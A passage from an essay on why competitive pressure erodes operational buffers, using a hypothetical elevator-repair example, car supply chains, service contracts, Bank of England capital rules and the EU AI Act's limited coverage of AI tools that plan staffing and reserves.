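An organization that wants to keep a buffer may be unable to afford it if its rivals operate without one. Suppose two companies offer elevator repairs to hospitals. One charges $125 a job and keeps five technicians, the fifth of whom is needed only in a flood. The other keeps four and charges $100. If hospitals compare only prices, they will choose the second. If the chance of a flood is 5% each year, there is a 77% chance of no flood in five years, and the first company may close in that time. AI managers could speed this up if they help the leaner company find and make cuts sooner.

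Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe similar pressure in the car industry. Carmakers push their direct suppliers to lower costs, which leads those suppliers to buy from cheaper, more distant companies. Mergers and the drive to use every supplier fully have also left less spare capacity for the most critical components.

Even a company that survives until the flood doesn't get the full value of its reserve, because its spare technician will probably also repair elevators for its rival's customers, who paid nothing to keep the technician available during the quiet years.

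Contracts can solve part of the problem. Google might promise business customers 99.9% availability for its paid office software, agree to penalties if it falls short, and set itself a stricter internal target. The margin between the two targets is then worth money to Google because it helps the company avoid penalties. Hospitals could demand compensation for each day an elevator is out of order, or ask bidders for their survival times. But a penalty doesn't help much if a flood bankrupts the company that owes it.

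### Should regulators require buffers?

Regulation makes all competitors pay for the reserve, so the careful ones don't lose business to the others. Regulators can also consider harm outside the company. A bank that fails can bring down other banks, and its shareholders have little reason to pay to protect those banks.

The main argument against regulation is that regulators may choose the wrong amount. As with New York's maternity units, one number for every hospital would be too high for some and too low for others. Even bank regulators, who have years of data, keep revising their answer. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from around 14% of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for risk) to around 13%. It weighed the cost of more expensive loans against the benefit of fewer and milder crises. Some respondents wanted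 the benchmark kept or raised, while others thought requirements could safely fall further.

Rules can also shift an activity to organizations they don't cover. Some respondents told the Bank of England that capital requirements had pushed lending toward private funds and other lenders with weaker oversight. The Bank replied that such lenders may be better placed to make some risky loans, because they don't hold people's deposits.

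Mandatory buffers seem easiest to justify where a failure would spread widely and customers can't protect themselves by contract, as with banks, power grids and intensive care. The case is much weaker for a company that sells elevator motors, since its customers can keep a few spares. Between these extremes, a regulator could require organizations to run drills or publish their survival times without setting the size of their buffers.

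Current AI laws do little to protect operational reserves. The European Union's AI Act will require risk management and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems used to decide whether to dismiss individual workers. Software that chose which technician to dismiss would probably be covered, but software that only decided how many technicians or spare motors to keep might not be. Even where the act applies, it doesn't set a minimum reserve. Older rules for particular industries, such as those on bank capital and nurse staffing, give stronger protection, and they bind an organization whether a person or an AI manager makes the plan.
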